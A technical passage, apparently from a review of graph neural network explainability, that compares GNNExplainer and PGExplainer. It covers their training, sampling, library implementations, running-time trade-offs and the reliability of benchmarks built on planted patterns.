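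The node example in DGL's documentation appears to show this. It explains a one-layer network's prediction on a computation graph with four nodes and 12 edges. Only edges that point into the explained node can affect a one-layer prediction, and there are at most four of those, even counting a link from the node to itself. Yet seven edges have weights above 0.8, so at least three are irrelevant. PyTorch Geometric would have excluded these edges because their gradient is zero, but its check does not catch edges whose influence is tiny.

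A user can test for this by running GNNExplainer several times with different starting values. Edges that keep a high weight in every run are more credible than edges that appear in only one. In the two-edge example, however, a and b might alternate between runs even though both are valid explanations.

*Learning Mechanically Driven Emergent Behavior with Message Passing Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on predicting mechanical behaviour, trained ten networks from different starting weights and applied GNNExplainer to each one's prediction for the same graph. The masks disagreed. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks had learned different features, which correct masks should reflect, but it could also mean that GNNExplainer is unstable.

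Some networks are also easier to explain than others. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to respond well to a few steps of GNNExplainer's optimisation. On two datasets, GNNExplainer started and finished with a lower loss on these networks than on ordinary ones, and the training did not reduce their accuracy.

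### From weights to a subgraph

The optimisation gives every edge a weight, but the user must still decide which edges to include in the explanation. Ying and colleagues choose a target number of edges and use the highest threshold that keeps at least that many, including any tied at the threshold. For a node's prediction, they then keep only the connected piece that contains the node, and for a whole graph they keep the largest connected piece. They justify this by noting that the known answers in their datasets are all connected. This is reasonable when the user also knows that the answer is connected, but that information wouldn't be available on a new problem.

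The last step is needed because high-weight edges don't always connect to the explained node. Li and Saúde note that the top-ranked edges may include none attached to that node, so they add a penalty to keep at least one.

Other researchers set the threshold differently, and the choice can matter as much as the mask. *Zorro* (2021) keeps the top 30% or 50% of the mask's entries when it compares GNNExplainer with methods whose masks already contain only zeros and ones. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, uses the mask's average value as the threshold. For one network on the citation graph Cora, this gave explanations with about 108 elements. They included everything in the reference answer, but only 11% of their elements were part of it. A stricter threshold would have returned fewer elements and might have missed some of the right ones.

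A larger size limit can also raise GNNExplainer's scores. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports that GNNExplainer's fidelity score on MUTAG rose from 0.218 to 0.322 when the limit on explanation size rose from 6 to 12. Comparisons between explainers are therefore hard to interpret unless every method is allowed the same number of edges.

Trimming can even reverse the prediction. If the optimisation in the two-edge example stopped with both weights at 0.45, the network would give the label a probability of 0.975 on the weighted graph. A threshold of 0.5 would remove both edges and lower the probability to 0.01. Neither library would warn of this, because each returns the weights and by default leaves thresholding to the user.

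### Prototypes for a whole class

Ying and colleagues combine several explanations for a class into a prototype to find what they have in common. They pick as a reference the node whose final representation is closest to the class average, then align the other explanations with that node's explanation. They match nodes so that the edges and features of the two subgraphs agree as closely as possible, and give each edge in the prototype the median weight of the aligned edges. A prototype built from ten explanations of mutagenic molecules contained the nitro group.

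The median protects the prototype from a few bad explanations, but it also leaves out less common reasons. If six molecules in a class of ten are mutagenic because of a nitro group and four because of an amino group, the amino group's edges have a median weight of zero and drop out of the prototype. Alignment is also difficult, since finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share is NP-hard, and Ying and colleagues say the problem needs more research. GNNExplainer builds the prototype only after fitting all ten masks separately, so explaining the first nine molecules doesn't make the tenth easier to explain.

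## PGExplainer: a shared network that samples edges

PGExplainer replaces GNNExplainer's separate mask for each prediction with one small explainer network, which learns from many predictions and can then explain new ones without refitting. Luo and colleagues designed it for datasets too large to explain one prediction at a time.

### The training loop

The user supplies a trained GNN and a set of training instances, which are whole graphs or nodes with their computation graphs.

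1. Run the frozen GNN on each instance. Store its predicted class probabilities and the node embeddings, which are the nodes' numbers after the last message-passing layer.
2. For each edge, join the embeddings of its two endpoints into one list and feed it to the explainer network, which outputs a single number, ω. If the prediction is about a node, the list also includes that node's embedding, because an edge can matter to one node and not to another.
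3. Draw a random number for each edge and combine it with ω to get an edge weight between 0 and 1. Do this K times to get K weighted versions of the graph.
4. Run the frozen GNN on all K versions. Compute the cross-entropy between each prediction and the stored one, and average the K results.
5. Add up the losses of all the instances, including the penalties, and adjust the explainer network to lower the total. Go back to step 2.

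Luo and colleagues repeat this for 30 rounds. Their pseudocode updates the explainer network once per round, after processing all the instances, for a total of 30 updates.

The explainer network is small, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the graphs. In the PGExplainer experiments, each embedding has 20 numbers, so the network has 40 inputs for whole-graph predictions and 60 for node predictions. With one hidden layer of 64 units, it has about 2,700 learned parameters in the first case and 4,000 in the second. GNNExplainer learns one number per edge, so explaining all 4,337 molecules in the version of MUTAG used in these experiments would require 266,894 numbers.

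In 2024 Luo, Zhao and colleagues published an extended journal version of the work, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. They tried a linear model, a deeper network and a GNN as the explainer network, and found that more complex designs did no better. They attribute this to the embeddings already summarising each node's features and surroundings, which leaves little for the explainer network to learn.

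Because PGExplainer relies on embeddings, it needs access to the GNN's internals. DGL requires a model that can return its embeddings and accept edge weights as input. Some standard layers, such as GIN, do not use edge weights. In *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) had to modify GIN to multiply each message by the weight of its edge. Otherwise, the edge weights would not have affected the prediction.

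### Drawing an edge weight

Sampling a subgraph by keeping each edge with probability θ gives no useful gradient for learning θ. Each edge is either dropped (0) or kept (1), and a slight change in θ almost never changes that result, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere.

PGExplainer draws from the concrete distribution instead, which is a smooth stand-in for the coin flip:

ê = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ)

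Here ê is the edge's weight, ε is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. ω is the log-odds of keeping the edge, log(θ/(1 − θ)), where θ is the keep-probability. An edge with ω = 0 has a keep-probability of 0.5, compared with 0.881 for ω = 2 and 0.119 for ω = −2.

Gradients pass through this formula because all the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on ω. Once ε is drawn, ê is a smooth function of ω, with slope ê(1 − ê)/τ. The gradient runs back from the loss through the frozen GNN to ê, then to ω, and then to the explainer network.

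The weights for an edge with ω = 2 show what the temperature does:

| Random draw ε | τ = 5 | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.451 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.698 | 0.891 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

At any temperature τ, the weight is above 0.5 whenever ε is above 0.119, which happens in 88.1% of draws. The temperature only sets how far the weight lies from 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the weight approaches either 0 or 1, and sampling it becomes a biased coin flip again.

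As with the coin flip, the slope can all but vanish at low temperatures. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.098 at τ = 2 but only about 0.00000002 at τ = 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, it is 1.07. At low temperatures, most draws would therefore barely change the explainer network, and a few would change it a lot. Luo and colleagues also warn that small temperatures can hinder training, and they found that relatively high ones worked well in practice.

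### Weighted graphs in place of subgraphs

The published schedule lowers the temperature from τ = 5 to τ = 2, passing 3.16 at the halfway point. At these temperatures, PGExplainer samples mostly intermediate edge weights, so during training the GNN almost never receives a real subgraph, in which each edge is either present or absent. For an edge with ω = 2, more than 99.9% of the sampled weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at τ = 5, and 91% do at τ = 2. At τ = 0.1, only 5% would.

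PGExplainer's weights leave much of the gap in loss between GNNExplainer's average graph and hard subgraphs. In the two-edge example with both keep-probabilities at 0.5, the loss was 0.010 on the average graph and averaged 1.156 over hard subgraphs. With PGExplainer's weights, the average loss is about 0.02 at τ = 5 and 0.09 at τ = 2. Both weights are rarely close to zero together at these temperatures, so the training loss includes little of the increase in loss from removing both edges.

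In the journal version, Luo and colleagues tested how much the randomness contributes by drawing ε from between s and 1 − s and varying s from 0 to 0.5. At s = 0.5 every draw is 0.5, so the shared network produces a fixed soft mask, σ(ω/τ). On MUTAG, random draws gave consistently better explanations than this fixed mask. On Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, PGExplainer beat the fixed mask when s was between 0.1 and 0.3. With s = 0.1, the edge in the table would get weights between 0.475 and 0.891 at τ = 2. Moderate noise therefore helped on both datasets, but the results do not show that the explainer benefits from sampling anything like whole subgraphs.

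Guerra and colleagues changed the sampling so that each edge is either kept or removed. They were concerned about "introduced evidence", meaning that a partial edge weight can create a signal that is not in the original graph. Their method samples a soft weight for each edge, rounds it to 0 or 1 using a threshold, and runs the GNN on the resulting graph. To compute gradients, it uses the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the soft weight. The GNN therefore runs on real subgraphs, but the gradients are approximate. The entropy penalty was also unnecessary in their experiments, since the weights were already 0 or 1. They applied the method to a GNN that processes many altered copies of each graph and did not compare rounded and soft weights on the same model, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

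### The size penalty in the paper and in the code

Luo and colleagues write the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of ω, which, taken literally, would not make explanations smaller. It would penalise an edge at ω = −3 (a keep-probability of 0.047) as much as one at ω = 3 (0.953). Because the absolute value is lowest at ω = 0, where the keep-probability is one half, the penalty would pull confidently rejected edges back towards 0.5 and work against the entropy penalty. The paper also describes the term as penalising edge weights, which suggests that the formula is a notational error.

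The libraries support that reading. DIG and DGL both apply the size penalty to the sampled weights, ê, which it pushes towards zero. Their versions also depart from the paper in other ways:

| | Luo and colleagues | DIG | DGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the cross-entropy | All class probabilities | Predicted label only | Predicted label only |
| Weighted graphs per instance and round | K | 1 | 1 |
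| Temperature | 5 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 (in its example) |
| Size penalty applies to | ω, as printed | ê | ê |
| Size coefficient | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entropy coefficient | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The most important change is that the target is now a single label. This makes the loss the same kind as GNNExplainer's, and it no longer penalises a subgraph that raises the label's probability. The entropy coefficient is also 2,000 times smaller, so the entropy term pushes weights towards 0 or 1 much less strongly.

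Both libraries store an undirected edge as two directed ones, draw a weight for each direction and use the average. Even at a very low temperature, the average is about 0.5 when one draw is near 0 and the other near 1, which happens 21% of the time if both directions have ω = 2.

DGL's code has a more serious problem. During training, it detaches the GNN's predicted probabilities from the gradient calculation before computing the loss. The cross-entropy therefore counts towards the reported loss but cannot change the explainer network, which learns only from the penalties. The size penalty pushes all the edge weights down, and nothing pushes up the weights of the edges that preserve the prediction. A fair comparison using this version needs that line corrected first, because low scores would otherwise reflect the bug rather than the method.

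PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* also needs training before it can explain anything. Its documentation example uses the paper's 30 rounds and learning rate of 0.003.

### Budget and connectivity penalties

The budget penalty, Luo and colleagues' softer limit on size, is

max(0, sum of all ê − B)

where B is the largest total edge weight the user will accept. With B = 5, a total of 4.2 costs nothing and a total of 7.5 costs 2.5. Below the budget there is no pressure to remove edges, so an irrelevant edge can stay in the explanation.

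The budget applies to the total edge weight, which at high temperatures is a poor guide to the number of edges kept. If the explainer randomly kept or dropped each edge, twenty edges with ω = −2 would leave an average of 2.4. At τ = 5, each still has a weight of about 0.4, for a total of about 8, so the budget would penalize edges the explainer has already mostly rejected. DGL uses the budget form but sets B to 0.01, the same value as the penalty's coefficient. The total weight of almost any graph exceeds 0.01, so in practice the budget acts as an ordinary size penalty.

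Luo and colleagues also tried a connectivity penalty outside their main experiments. It compares each pair of edges that share a node. For weights ê₁ and ê₂ it is a cross-entropy:

−[ê₁ log ê₂ + (1 − ê₁) log(1 − ê₂)]

The penalty is 0.325 for two neighbouring edges that both have weight 0.9 or both have weight 0.1, and 2.083 if one has weight 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore favours similar weights on neighbouring edges, which is not quite the same as requiring a connected explanation. It also penalises every correct boundary, such as where a nitro group joins the rest of a molecule, because an edge that belongs in the explanation meets one that does not.

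Its measured effect was small. Luo and colleagues counted the separate pieces in explanations on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, a similar dataset with 3-by-3 grids in place of rings. They report that the average fell from 1.62 to 1.50, so explanations in several pieces remained common. They describe the drop as a 20% improvement because the ideal is one piece and the excess fell from 0.62 to 0.50.

### What independence and sharing rule out

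PGExplainer draws each edge independently, so it has to learn only one probability per edge, but this limits which distributions over subgraphs it can represent. If a prediction needs all six edges of a ring and each edge is kept with probability 0.881, a hard draw contains the whole ring only 47% of the time. The explainer can fix this by raising all six probabilities towards 1.

PGExplainer samples each edge independently, so it cannot represent a choice between edges. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the prediction, the ideal distribution would keep exactly one of them, each half the time. Independent draws with probabilities of 0.5 also produce subgraphs with both edges or neither. To avoid subgraphs with neither, the explainer must always keep one particular edge or both.

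The shared network sometimes determines that choice. In a symmetrical molecule with a nitro group at each end of a carbon ring, the matching bonds have identical embeddings. The explainer network must give them the same ω, so it cannot select one group over the other, as GNNExplainer can when its random starting weights differ. If the two edges in the earlier example must share one probability, and each unit of probability adds 0.05 to the loss, the expected loss over hard subgraphs is lowest when that probability is about 0.99, so both edges stay in. An objective that rewards only sufficiency can thus lead to an explanation that is also necessary, because the explainer network must give both edges the same probability.

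Sharing can also make an explanation wrong. For whole-graph predictions, the explainer network takes node embeddings as input, with nothing describing the whole graph. In a three-layer GNN, each embedding covers only the part of the graph within three edges of its node. Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" only when a molecule contains both a nitro group and a distant amino group. The nitro group then affects the prediction only if the amino group is present. But if the nitro group's surroundings are the same in two molecules, one with the amino group and one without, its bonds get the same ω in both. GNNExplainer could score those bonds differently because it fits each molecule separately.

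Guerra and colleagues note that PGExplainer also fails if the GNN relies only on node features. In that case, no set of edges is the reason for the prediction, and PGExplainer has no feature mask to identify the features responsible.

### Explaining a new graph

To explain a new graph, PGExplainer runs the GNN once to get the embeddings, then runs the small network once over the edges. It does not sample edges at this stage. DIG uses σ(ω) as each edge's weight, and the edges with the highest weights form the explanation.

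These weights are more extreme than the ones the GNN received in training. An edge with ω = 2 gets 0.881, while its median training weight at τ = 2 was 0.731. The ranking of edges stays the same because σ increases with ω, but the weights should not be read as calibrated probabilities, since training doesn't test whether hard subgraphs sampled with those probabilities would preserve the prediction.

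The user still has to choose how many edges to keep. Luo and colleagues illustrate their results with as many edges as the planted pattern contains, or ten for MUTAG. DIG's default is also ten, but when it scores an explanation it counts the two directions of a bond separately, so ten entries correspond to five bonds. Its plotting function doubles the number for undirected graphs, so the picture can show a larger subgraph than the one DIG scored. DIG also scores the nodes that the selected edges touch, not the edges themselves.

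Because the last stage has no randomness, a trained PGExplainer always returns the same explanation for the same graph. Training is random, however, so different starting values and draws can produce different explainer networks. To check stability, a user has to train PGExplainer several times, whereas GNNExplainer only requires refitting one mask.

The shared scoring function also makes it possible to average edge scores over many graphs if their nodes match. In the journal version, Luo and colleagues did this with brain scans of 460 people. Each person's graph had the same 76 brain regions as nodes, and a GNN predicted which of two groups the person belonged to, where the groups were defined by a summary of 151 behavioural measures. The researchers averaged PGExplainer's scores over each group to get an importance for each region, without the graph alignment that GNNExplainer's prototypes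 require. The resulting pattern had a rank correlation of 0.33 with one from a conventional statistical analysis. This modest agreement concerns what is known about the brain and does not test whether the scores reflect what the GNN used. Molecules have no such matching nodes, so summarising a whole class of them would still require alignment.

### Running time and the break-even point

Luo and colleagues report that explaining a new graph with |E| edges takes O(|E|) time with PGExplainer and O(T|E|) with GNNExplainer, where T is the number of optimisation steps. Both times grow in proportion to the number of edges, but GNNExplainer repeats its pass over the edges T times, usually 100 to 300.

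The comparison omits PGExplainer's training, which takes 30 rounds, each with K passes over every training instance. With K = 1, that is 30 passes per instance, fewer than GNNExplainer needs to explain one. Training on N instances should then take about as much computation as explaining 0.1N to 0.3N instances with GNNExplainer.

The journal version reports measured times, including 42.6 seconds for PGExplainer "w/ Training" on MUTAG. The table lists this figure under average times but doesn't make clear whether it is an average per explanation or the total for one training run. Only the total is plausible. If 42.6 seconds were the average over all 4,337 MUTAG molecules, the whole process would have taken 51 hours, or about 1.4 seconds per pass with one draw per molecule. By comparison, GNNExplainer took 0.41 seconds per explanation on the same dataset, or about 4 milliseconds per pass if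 it ran for 100 steps.

If the figure is a one-off total, PGExplainer becomes the cheaper method once the number of explanations exceeds

training time / (GNNExplainer's time per explanation − PGExplainer's time per explanation)

On BA-Shapes, for example, this is 4,620 / (650.6 − 10.9) = 7.2, so PGExplainer is ahead from the eighth explanation.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, training | Explanations needed to break even |
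|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 ms | 10.9 ms | 4.6 s | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 ms | 24.1 ms | 25.4 s | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 690 ms | 6.4 ms | 6.1 s | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 ms | 6.7 ms | 18.5 s | 27 |
| BA-2Motifs | 935 ms | 80.1 ms | 9.9 s | 12 |
| MUTAG | 410 ms | 9.7 ms | 42.6 s | 107 |

BA-Shapes is a random graph with 80 house-shaped patterns attached, and BA-Community joins two such graphs. On all six datasets, PGExplainer saves as much time as its training took within about a hundred explanations. The times that Yuan and colleagues measured when they introduced SubgraphX give a similar result, 23 explanations.

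Luo and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 108 times, which is the ratio for a single explanation on Tree-Cycles, excluding training. In practice, the speed-up depends on how many explanations the user needs. For one MUTAG molecule, GNNExplainer takes 0.4 seconds and PGExplainer takes 43, including training. For 1,000 molecules, GNNExplainer takes almost seven minutes and PGExplainer takes 52 seconds with training, which is about eight times faster. Excluding training, PGExplainer is 42 times faster per explanation on MUTAG, but the overall speed-up approaches that figure only after many thousands of explanations.

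PGExplainer's speed advantage over GNNExplainer also depends on the GNN and the code. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a standard graph convolutional network and another group's implementation, GNNExplainer's time on MUTAG fell from 410 to 92 milliseconds and PGExplainer's rose from 9.7 to 15.9. PGExplainer was then only about six times faster on MUTAG, though still 103 times faster on Tree-Cycles.

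These times don't include the search for good settings. Training PGExplainer ten times with different penalties takes ten times as long, which would raise the break-even point on MUTAG to more than 1,000 explanations. GNNExplainer also has settings to tune, but a user can try them on a handful of predictions.

### How many training instances it needs

PGExplainer would need even less computation if it could learn from a few examples. Luo and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances from each of the five synthetic datasets. They split the remaining instances equally between a validation set, for choosing settings, and a test set. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the planted pattern ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

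As the number of training instances grew, the AUC rose and varied less between repeated runs. The gain was small on the easier datasets, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, where the plots in the paper's *Supplementary Material* cover a range of only about 0.96 to 1, so a single training instance was nearly enough. The plots cover about 0.8 to 1 for BA-Community and 0.6 to 1 for Tree-Grid and BA-2Motifs, so extra instances could help more on those datasets. Luo and colleagues cite the good results with few instances as their reason for leaving training time out of the speed comparison.

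That argument is weaker for real data. The patterns within each synthetic dataset are copies of one or two shapes, so the explainer network can learn most of what it has to find from one example. Molecules can be mutagenic for many reasons, and the experiment did not include MUTAG. The validation sets were also far larger than the training sets. If the researchers chose the settings by AUC, they needed the correct explanation for every validation instance, which a user with a new dataset would not have.

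## Tests on graphs with planted patterns

Computing an AUC requires knowing which edges are correct. Real data rarely includes this information, so Ying and colleagues built artificial graphs in which a pattern they chose determines the label. Their datasets, together with one that Luo and colleagues added, became the standard test of whether an explainer finds the right edges.

### How the graphs are built

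1. Generate a base graph. This is either a balanced binary tree or a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, which grows one node at a time, with new nodes tending to link to nodes that already have many links.
2. Attach copies of a small pattern, or motif, to randomly chosen nodes. In the node datasets, also add some random edges as noise.
3. Label each node by its place in the pattern, or each graph by the pattern it contains.
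4. Train a GNN to predict the labels.
5. Explain the network's predictions and check whether the highest edge weights fall on the pattern.

In most of these datasets, every node has the same features, a list of ten ones, so the network can tell nodes apart only by the structure around them.

| Dataset | Base | Pattern | Label to predict | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | One BA graph with 300 nodes | 80 "houses" | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside | 97% |
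| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs, joined | Houses | Position and community | 93% |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree | Six-node rings | In a ring or not | 99% |
| Tree-Grid | Binary tree | 3-by-3 grids | In a grid or not | 94% |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 small BA graphs | A house or a five-node ring | Which of the two | 100% |
| MUTAG | 4,337 molecules | NO2 and NH2 groups | Mutagenic or not | 87% |

A house is a square with a triangular roof, which makes five nodes and six edges.

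Unlike the other datasets, MUTAG has no planted pattern. Researchers have to choose its "correct" edges based on chemists' knowledge of what makes molecules mutagenic. Luo and colleagues count only the edges in NO2 and NH2 groups as correct. They treat carbon rings as part of the base graph because rings occur in both classes, and they score only the mutagenic molecules because the harmless ones have no agreed pattern. Ying and colleagues had earlier presented the carbon ring as part of a correct explanation. Under Luo and colleagues' rule, ring edges are errors, which lowers GNNExplainer's score on MUTAG.

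### Scoring with AUC

Both papers compute the AUC by pairing each pattern edge with each edge outside the pattern and finding the share of pairs in which the pattern edge has the higher weight. A tie counts as half.

Suppose three pattern edges have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four other edges have weights of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 pairs with one edge of each kind. The pattern edge has the higher weight in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.917.

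The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so researchers do not have to choose how many edges to keep. For the same reason, an explainer can have a high AUC and still produce a useless subgraph. For example, a computation graph might contain a house with six edges and 100 other edges. If six of the other edges rank above the whole house and the remaining 94 rank below it, the AUC is 0.94, but a user who keeps the top six edges would see none of the house's edges.

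### The original figures and a conflicting table

Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer on all six datasets. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) published very different figures for the same two methods in *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. Their own method, GFlowExplainer, builds a connected subgraph one node at a time.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer (Luo and colleagues) | PGExplainer (Luo and colleagues) | GNNExplainer (Li and colleagues) | PGExplainer (Li and colleagues) |
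|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.974 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.884 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.574 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.673 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.499 | 0.133 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.498 | 0.843 |

The two tables give fairly similar results for PGExplainer on BA-Shapes, BA-Community and MUTAG, but most of their other results differ. In the later table, GNNExplainer does no better than chance on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, and PGExplainer does worse than GNNExplainer on two datasets. Each paper's own method ranks first in its table, on all six datasets in the earlier paper and on five of six in the later one.

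PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2Motifs was 0.133, far below the 0.5 expected from ranking edges at random. It usually ranked the pattern's edges below the rest, so reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.867. PGExplainer had learned to tell the pattern from the base graph, but it gave the higher weights to the base graph's edges.

Random seeds cannot explain the disagreement. Both groups ran PGExplainer ten times per dataset, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.021 in the earlier table or 0.084 in the later one. The tables differ by 0.41 on Tree-Cycles and 0.79 on BA-2Motifs. The set-ups must therefore differ, and several differences could be responsible.

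The first is the network being explained. Li and colleagues took their trained networks from a replication of PGExplainer by Holdijk, Boon and colleagues (2021). According to the README in PGExplainer's code repository, this replication used different graph convolutional networks from the original. For predictions about whole graphs, the original network pooled node values by taking their maximum, whereas the replication's network joined the maximum and the mean. This could matter on BA-2Motifs, where a graph has 25 nodes and the pattern only five. A few pattern nodes can determine the maximum by having the largest values, but the mean always includes the 20 base nodes, so deleting edges between them can change the prediction.

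Using ready-made networks also meant accepting whatever data split the replication had used. Luo and colleagues had trained their own networks on 80% of the data and used 10% each for validation and testing.

The original PGExplainer runs in TensorFlow, while Li and colleagues ran their experiments in PyTorch. Their paper lists GFlowExplainer's settings and refers readers to public repositories for the other methods.

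GNNExplainer may have run for far fewer than 100 steps in the later paper. This is a conjecture based on its running time, which was 34 milliseconds per explanation on BA-2Motifs, compared with 935 in the earlier paper. At 100 steps, each step would have taken a third of a millisecond, which is very little time to run a three-layer network forwards and backwards, though faster hardware and code may explain part of the difference. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would move each mask parameter by about 0.1, while the random starting values in a 25-node graph have a standard deviation of 0.28. The final ranking would then be mostly the initial random one, and the AUC would be close to 0.5, as it was.

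In the earlier table, GNNExplainer's figures for the four node datasets probably come from Ying and colleagues' experiments, not from new runs. They have no standard deviations, unlike its figures for BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. They also show the same improvements that Ying and colleagues claimed over two older methods, one based on gradients and one on attention weights: 43.0% on Tree-Grid and 17.1% on average. If so, the comparison with PGExplainer on these datasets is weaker, because GNNExplainer's results are for a network that another group trained.

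On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, where the comparison looks direct, PGExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer is much larger, at 0.184 and 0.146. But gradient methods, which compute edge importance directly from the trained network without fitting a mask, also scored higher than GNNExplainer, reaching 0.773 on BA-2Motifs and 0.783 on MUTAG.

### The replication study

Reviewers at the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the PGExplainer paper in 2020, had asked Luo and colleagues to make sure that others could reproduce it. Holdijk, Boon and colleagues tried the following year and found that they needed the code as well as the paper.

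The published descriptions of these datasets contain small inconsistencies. The conference paper gives BA-2Motifs 800 graphs in its text and 1,000 in its table. Both the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers describe Tree-Cycles as a tree with 80 six-node rings, but the graph has 871 nodes. The tree uses 511 of them, and the remaining 360 are enough for only 60 rings.

The replication also found that the code wrongly left batch normalisation in training mode while the explainers were being evaluated. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers in each layer of a network by their mean and spread. During training it computes these from the current batch of data, and afterwards it should use fixed averages stored during training. In training mode, weakening an edge changes the batch's mean and spread, so the rescaling changes along with the mask. Both methods assume that the network stays fixed,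 and this error breaks that assumption.

Holdijk, Boon and colleagues replicated PGExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer but still doubted whether the evaluation was sound. Luo and colleagues, who developed PGExplainer, did not share these doubts.

Independent results therefore give some support to PGExplainer's lead, but not to its size. In the table by Li and colleagues, who used the replication's networks, PGExplainer is ahead on four of six datasets, but by only 0.034 on one of them, Tree-Cycles. Without tuning, either method may fall short of its published AUC on a new network. In an appendix to the conference paper, Luo and colleagues noted that tuning PGExplainer's settings on validation data raised some of its scores above the headline figures.

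Explanations can vary between runs even when the AUC is stable. GNNExplainer's AUC on BA-2Motifs in the later table is 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across ten seeds. Shuffling the edges of many graphs at random and averaging the results would give the same, even though every shuffle gives a different explanation. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measures stability directly by running each explainer five times on Tree-Grid and computing the structural Hamming distance between the results, which is the number of edges on which two explanations differ. This needs no planted pattern, so it would also work on real data.

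### When the network ignores the pattern

All these scores assume that the network uses the planted pattern. Faber and colleagues (2021) objected that it may not. The researchers know which pattern determined the label, but the network can use anything that predicts the label. If it uses something else, a faithful explanation will score badly and an unfaithful one may score well. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the main ways this can happen.

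A network can treat one class as a default. To tell houses from rings, it only has to recognise one of them. For example, a bias term, which is a constant added whatever the input, can make it predict "ring" unless it finds a house. The network then uses nothing in a ring graph as evidence for "ring", so no explainer can find such evidence.

*DT+GNN* (2022) tested a network made of decision trees, whose rules people can read. The network was trained to tell houses from cycles, but it learned only to recognize houses and classified everything else as a cycle. Suppose an explainer ranks the edges perfectly in every house graph and at random in every cycle graph. Its average AUC would be 0.75, even though it made no mistakes about the network. GNNExplainer's original score on BA-2Motifs was 0.742. Either a faithful explainer or a mediocre one could get that score, so the score alone doesn't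 show whether GNNExplainer was right.

However, a default class alone does not explain PGExplainer's AUC of 0.133. If that figure is an average over equal numbers of house and ring graphs, the house graphs averaged at most 0.266, even if every ring graph scored zero. PGExplainer would then have tended to rank the pattern's edges below the other edges in graphs that contained a pattern.

Redundant evidence is another problem, because a network that can identify a pattern from part of it need not use the rest. DT+GNN solved Tree-Cycles by checking whether a node has neighbours with exactly two connections. Nodes with two connections are common in rings and rare in a binary tree, where most inner nodes have three connections and leaves have one. For a node in a six-node ring, this check uses only the two edges to its neighbours and the two edges that lead on from them. *DT+GNN* argues that a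 correct explanation should leave out the two unused edges on the far side of the ring, but the benchmark counts them as correct.

A faithful explainer scores lower because of this. For a node two steps from where its ring joins the tree, the three-hop neighbourhood contains the six ring edges and the link to the tree, leaving aside random noise edges. If the explainer gives high weights to the four edges that matter and equal low weights to the other three, its AUC is (4 + 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.833. To score 1, it would have to rank the other two ring edges above the link to the tree, even though the network ignores all three.

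The same example shows what Faber and colleagues mean by a trivial explanation. A rule that ranks edges only by their distance from the node would put the same four edges first and tie the other three, so it would also score 0.833 without using the GNN. They say that nearest neighbours and personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them, are baselines that can do well in this way. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks, picking a random node or edge can be enough to recover the supposed answer. An explainer's AUC therefore means little unless a baseline that doesn't use the GNN scores clearly lower.

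Both problems arise even when the network predicts well. A network that predicts badly adds another, because it may have learned a different rule altogether. This is a particular concern on MUTAG, where the network was wrong about one molecule in eight.

DT+GNN shows that such shortcuts are available and that one kind of network uses them, but not how often ordinary GNNs do. Himmelhuber et al. (2021) tested the house pattern on a GNN itself. They measured the entropy of the network's prediction when it received only the house, and compared it with the entropy for simple alternatives, such as the target node alone or everything within the network's reach. If the network relied on the house, its prediction should have been most certain, with the lowest entropy, when it received only the house. The house did not consistently have the lowest entropy. For nodes at the top of a house, the entropy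 on the house alone was 1.21. The maximum for four classes is 1.39 in nats and 2 in bits, so the prediction was far from certain in either unit.

The network might use the house in the full graph but give a high-entropy prediction for the house alone, because an isolated house is an unfamiliar input. Low entropy would not have proved that the network uses the house either, since a network can be certain of the wrong label. Still, if the planted pattern is not sufficient for the network's prediction, it is a poor standard for judging an explainer that looks for sufficient subgraphs.

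### Better answer keys

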